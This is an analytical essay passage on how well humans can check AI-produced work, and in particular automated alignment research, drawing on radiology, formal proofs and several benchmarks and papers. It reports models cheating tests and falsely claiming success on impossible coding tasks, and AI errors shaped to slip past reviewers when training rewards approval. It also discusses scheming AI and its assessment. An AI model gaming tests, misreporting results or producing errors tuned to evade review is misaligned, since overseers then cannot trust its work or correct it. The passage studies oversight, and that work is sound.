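Radiology has such counterexamples. In 24 cases, the London arbitrators overruled an AI that had marked the cancer and nothing else, so marking the right place was not enough to convince them. Until a biopsy is done, an AI can't prove that a faint shadow is cancer in the way it can prove a security flaw by demonstrating an attack. The argument for AI critics is therefore much stronger where a critic can prove its point than where the reviewer has to judge it by eye.

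According to a further comment, a critic that reports flaws solves only part of the problem. People can fix each flaw it finds, but at some point they need a reason to believe that nothing else is wrong, which is a claim of absence, like calling a scan normal.

### What easy checks leave out

A reviewer who checks every property on the list may still miss problems, because the list itself may be wrong. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, which contrasts Wentworth's views with those of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, uses the example of ordinary household items such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a carpet. Wentworth expects that careful research into any one of them would usually reveal a flaw that makes its owner's life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Buyers don't notice these flaws, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. Wentworth expects much of the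 alignment work that people delegate to AI to fail in the same way, because people don't fully understand what they want or know what to look at.

One reader had the opposite experience with consumer goods, and mostly found clever features when learning more about popular products. The reader also argued that a product can be worth buying even if a much longer investigation would reveal possible improvements. That seems right for keyboards, but it is less reassuring when the hidden defect is in the evidence that a powerful AI is safe. Wentworth thinks there is a significant probability that handing most alignment work to AI will turn out well, but doesn't expect it to.

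Similarly, an AI and a radiologist can both correctly read a lifelong smoker's chest X-ray as normal even though the patient needs a CT scan.

Jason Wei's conditions for easy verification help to predict where this will happen. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* lists five:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Anyone can check a solution within seconds.
- It is possible to check many solutions at once.
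- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, as well as pass or fail them.

A Sudoku grid meets the first four criteria. A radiology report falls short on most of them, because specialists disagree, a reading takes minutes, and doctors' opinions of a report are a poor guide to its errors. A new diet does worse. Wei notes that anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this is good for people would take years.

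Wei is mainly interested in training. An AI can practice a task millions of times if a computer can score each attempt, so Wei expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. If so, AI will improve fastest at whatever people can measure, and a reviewer who sees excellent measured results may wrongly assume that the unmeasured work is equally good.

People can also make a task easier to check by preparing for it. Reading a program to confirm that it works is tedious. If someone has already written tests for most of what it should do, a computer can run them on any number of attempts, though the tests check only what their writer thought of.

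### Proofs that a computer checks

Proofs written in a formal language are the strongest example of work that is easy to check. A program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step is invalid, so nobody has to understand the proof or trust its author.

A comment under *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* explains why having a proof helps. No method can tell, for every program, whether the program computes a given function, but a proof that it does is easy to check.

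Suppose an AI writes a program, along with a formal proof that no input up to a certain size can make it crash with a memory error. To check a similar claim, that a scan shows nothing abnormal, a radiologist has to search the whole scan again. The proof covers every input in its range, and a computer can check it one step at a time. Nobody has to run the program to check the proof, which also avoids the risk of running dangerous code.

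With a proof checker, sending work back is safe even if the AI usually fails. In the example where the AI was wrong 90% of the time, a checker that catches every invalid proof would accept only valid ones. Its accuracy doesn't fall over time or when errors are rare. Wentworth's halting example also becomes harmless if the author has to supply a formal proof with the program.

People still have to judge whether the proved statement is the one they wanted. The proof about memory errors doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the program gives the right answer. A proof checker can't catch the mistake if someone remembers the proof as "this program is secure."

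Reading the statement can take far less effort than producing the proof. If experts needed 20 person-years to write a proof, a specialist who spent a month on the statement would use 0.4% as much time. But the specialist has to notice any requirement that the statement omits, and nothing in the text shows that it is missing. A radiologist who confirms the findings in a draft has the same difficulty noticing a finding that the draft omits.

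The effort saved also depends on the property being proved. "Never crashes with a memory error" means much the same thing for any program. But a commenter on Wentworth's post about Christiano describes a programmer who delegates part of an app and wants proof that the code does what it should. Specifying this in a formal language could take at least as much work as writing the code. For some questions, nobody knows how to write the statement at all. The commenter's example is a proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for a particular buyer. The buyer could check every step and still not know whether the proof's assumptions about their long-term values were right.

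The claim "This AI won't try to deceive us" is more like the refrigerator case than the memory error case. Proofs can help secure the computers an AI runs on, but people will have to judge a lot of alignment research in other ways.

### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge safety research before anyone carries it out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the research proposals in response to questions based partly on real projects. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals in each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark uses only scores that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion. It contains the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points.

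The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the experts in 77%. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model was barely distinguishable from chance, and most of the other models were indistinguishable from it.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could do as well as researchers, partly because Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

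The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that only the researchers could talk to each other. One of the creators accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models had no web search and did little reasoning. Both groups might have done better with more time.

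The human results are just as relevant to whether people can supervise AI research. The 77% agreement applies to pairs where a researcher was confident and saw a large difference. Before discussion, agreement was 53%, close to chance. When researchers' confidence was only medium or weak, agreement stayed around chance even after discussion. A reviewer who must judge every proposal an AI writes will face many such cases.

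Here too, researchers can agree and still be wrong. If each pair has a right answer, and researchers are equally accurate and err independently, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. If they share mistaken ideas, their accuracy could be much lower. Nobody ran the proposed experiments, so the researchers' judgments can't be checked against results the way a radiologist's reading can be checked against a biopsy.

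AI does much better where experiments have a measurable score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models chose experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate AI programmed and ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the best human expert's score with less than half as much computing, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small models. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

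These studies differ too much to compare directly, but they fit Wei's prediction. AI is already good at research that a computer can score. When research needs an overall judgment, AI judges are unreliable and human experts often disagree. Leike's plan needs good evaluation of both kinds of research.

### Why reviewers may miss errors in AI research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider how a plan like Leike's could fail even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage it. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI helps to research whether the next one is safe. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).

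That estimate needs judgments for which there is no clear test and on which people tend to be wrong. For example, somebody has to decide how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a more powerful one. Human researchers make mistakes about this too. Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why an AI's mistakes may be harder for reviewers to find:

1. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones that judges don't notice.
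2. AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't. An AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.
3. The solution may depend on arguments or concepts that people can't follow.
4. AI agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so several results that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

The paper also expects AI to produce so much research that reviewers will have to hurry.

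The first reason is the biggest departure from ordinary review, and its effect is easy to misjudge. Suppose an AI makes 40 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones in 1,000 pieces of work, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Training on the reviewers' approval then removes nine-tenths of the obvious errors. The table uses these invented numbers to compare what happens if the subtle errors stay as common as before and if they become more common:

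| | Errors made | Errors caught | Detection rate (s) | Errors that escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50 | 38 | 76% | 12 |
| After training, still 10 subtle errors | 14 | 5.6 | 40% | 8.4 |
| After training, 16 subtle errors | 20 | 6.8 | 34% | 13.2 |

In the second row, the reviewers catch a much smaller share of the errors, but they miss fewer errors in total. The training does harm only in the third row, where the AI has learned to make new errors that look right. Reviewers would have trouble telling these two cases apart, because in both they find far fewer errors than before and could easily conclude that the AI is nearly perfect.

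A calculation also shows why the fourth reason matters. Suppose researchers think a new AI is equally likely to be scheming or not, and then read ten reassuring papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the AI is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on one shared assumption and together provide only as much evidence as one paper, it falls only to 33%. Each paper could be correct on its own, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong. Treating these papers as independent would be similar to the mistake radiologists made when they treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

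Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods of scalable oversight solve this problem. Most break a hard question into smaller ones that a person can judge. Some of the smaller questions will still need judgment, and the methods lack a good way to combine answers whose errors are related.

Most of this is argument rather than measurement, though the paper does cite evidence that AI models misbehave on tasks they can't do. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures measure how often models err (e), not how often reviewers miss the errors, and the paper acknowledges that many errors are currently easy to catch.

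### How far the medical evidence applies

Radiology and pathology are easier settings for a human checker than AI research could become, in three ways. First, a consultant who doubts a trainee's report can read the scan and write a new one. If people can't do an AI's research themselves, the comparison between checking the work and doing it no longer applies, and they have to choose between using the research and going without it. If we ignore the handling of flags, using it is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds V + e(1 − s)L. When L is enormous, a check that takes little effort doesn't help much unless very few errors get through.

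Many cancers that screening misses become apparent within two or three years, and screening programs can use those cases to improve. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research has no safe equivalent, because the first sign of an error may be harm from a powerful AI that is already in use. A hospital can also judge a method by its average results over thousands of patients, whereas the decision to release a particular AI is made only once.

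The third difference is that nobody trained the medical AI on the approval of the radiologists who checked it. The language models that draft reports may have been trained on people's ratings of their general answers, but that is a weaker pressure to produce work that checkers approve. Even so, the errors that checkers missed were the ones that looked plausible. In the trial of children's discharge documents, doctors caught most of the unsupported additions but missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. An AI trained on those doctors' approval might have made more of the abbreviation errors.

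In other ways, AI work could be easier to check than a scan. A program can come with tests, a theorem with a formal proof, and a report with links to its evidence. A reviewer can also ask the AI to explain a step or redo it more simply. Explanations are the weakest of these checks, since the AI may have learned to write ones that convince people. Persuasiveness doesn't affect whether a test passes or a formal proof is valid.

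Checking an AI's work may also save more time in some other fields than in radiology. A radiologist spends much of the time looking at the image, and a careful checker has to look at it again. Someone writing a program or a proof spends much of the time on failed attempts, which a checker doesn't have to see. So the finding that checking a draft takes about 80% as long as starting from nothing probably doesn't apply to programming or mathematics. It is more likely to apply to tasks such as searching a long set of documents for anything suspicious, where a careful checker would have to repeat the search.

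Finding rare errors should take a lot of work outside radiology and pathology too, because a checker has to review many correct results for each error found. Automatic checks avoid this work only if they raise few false alarms.

Correlated misses should also occur outside medicine, although the correlations will differ because two copies of an AI have far more in common than two radiologists. Corrections should also remain a poor measure of the remaining errors, because nothing about that finding is specific to medicine.

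It is less certain how often people will defer to an AI that is wrong. Programmers might do better than radiologists because they can run a test when they are unsure, or worse if they know that the AI is a better programmer than they are. The more experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but nobody has experience with work that only an AI can do.

The effect of rare errors on attention is also uncertain outside medicine and airport security. In most of the experiments, people searched images, usually for something they could recognize at a glance. Reading an argument requires more thought, which might keep reviewers alert or tire them sooner.

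Researchers could measure some of this directly. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This is similar to planting known cancers among real mammograms. They also suggest giving non-experts tasks that experts can judge, to see how well each method of oversight helps people check work beyond their own ability. Both experiments would give a value for s, but only for errors that someone already knows how to recognize.
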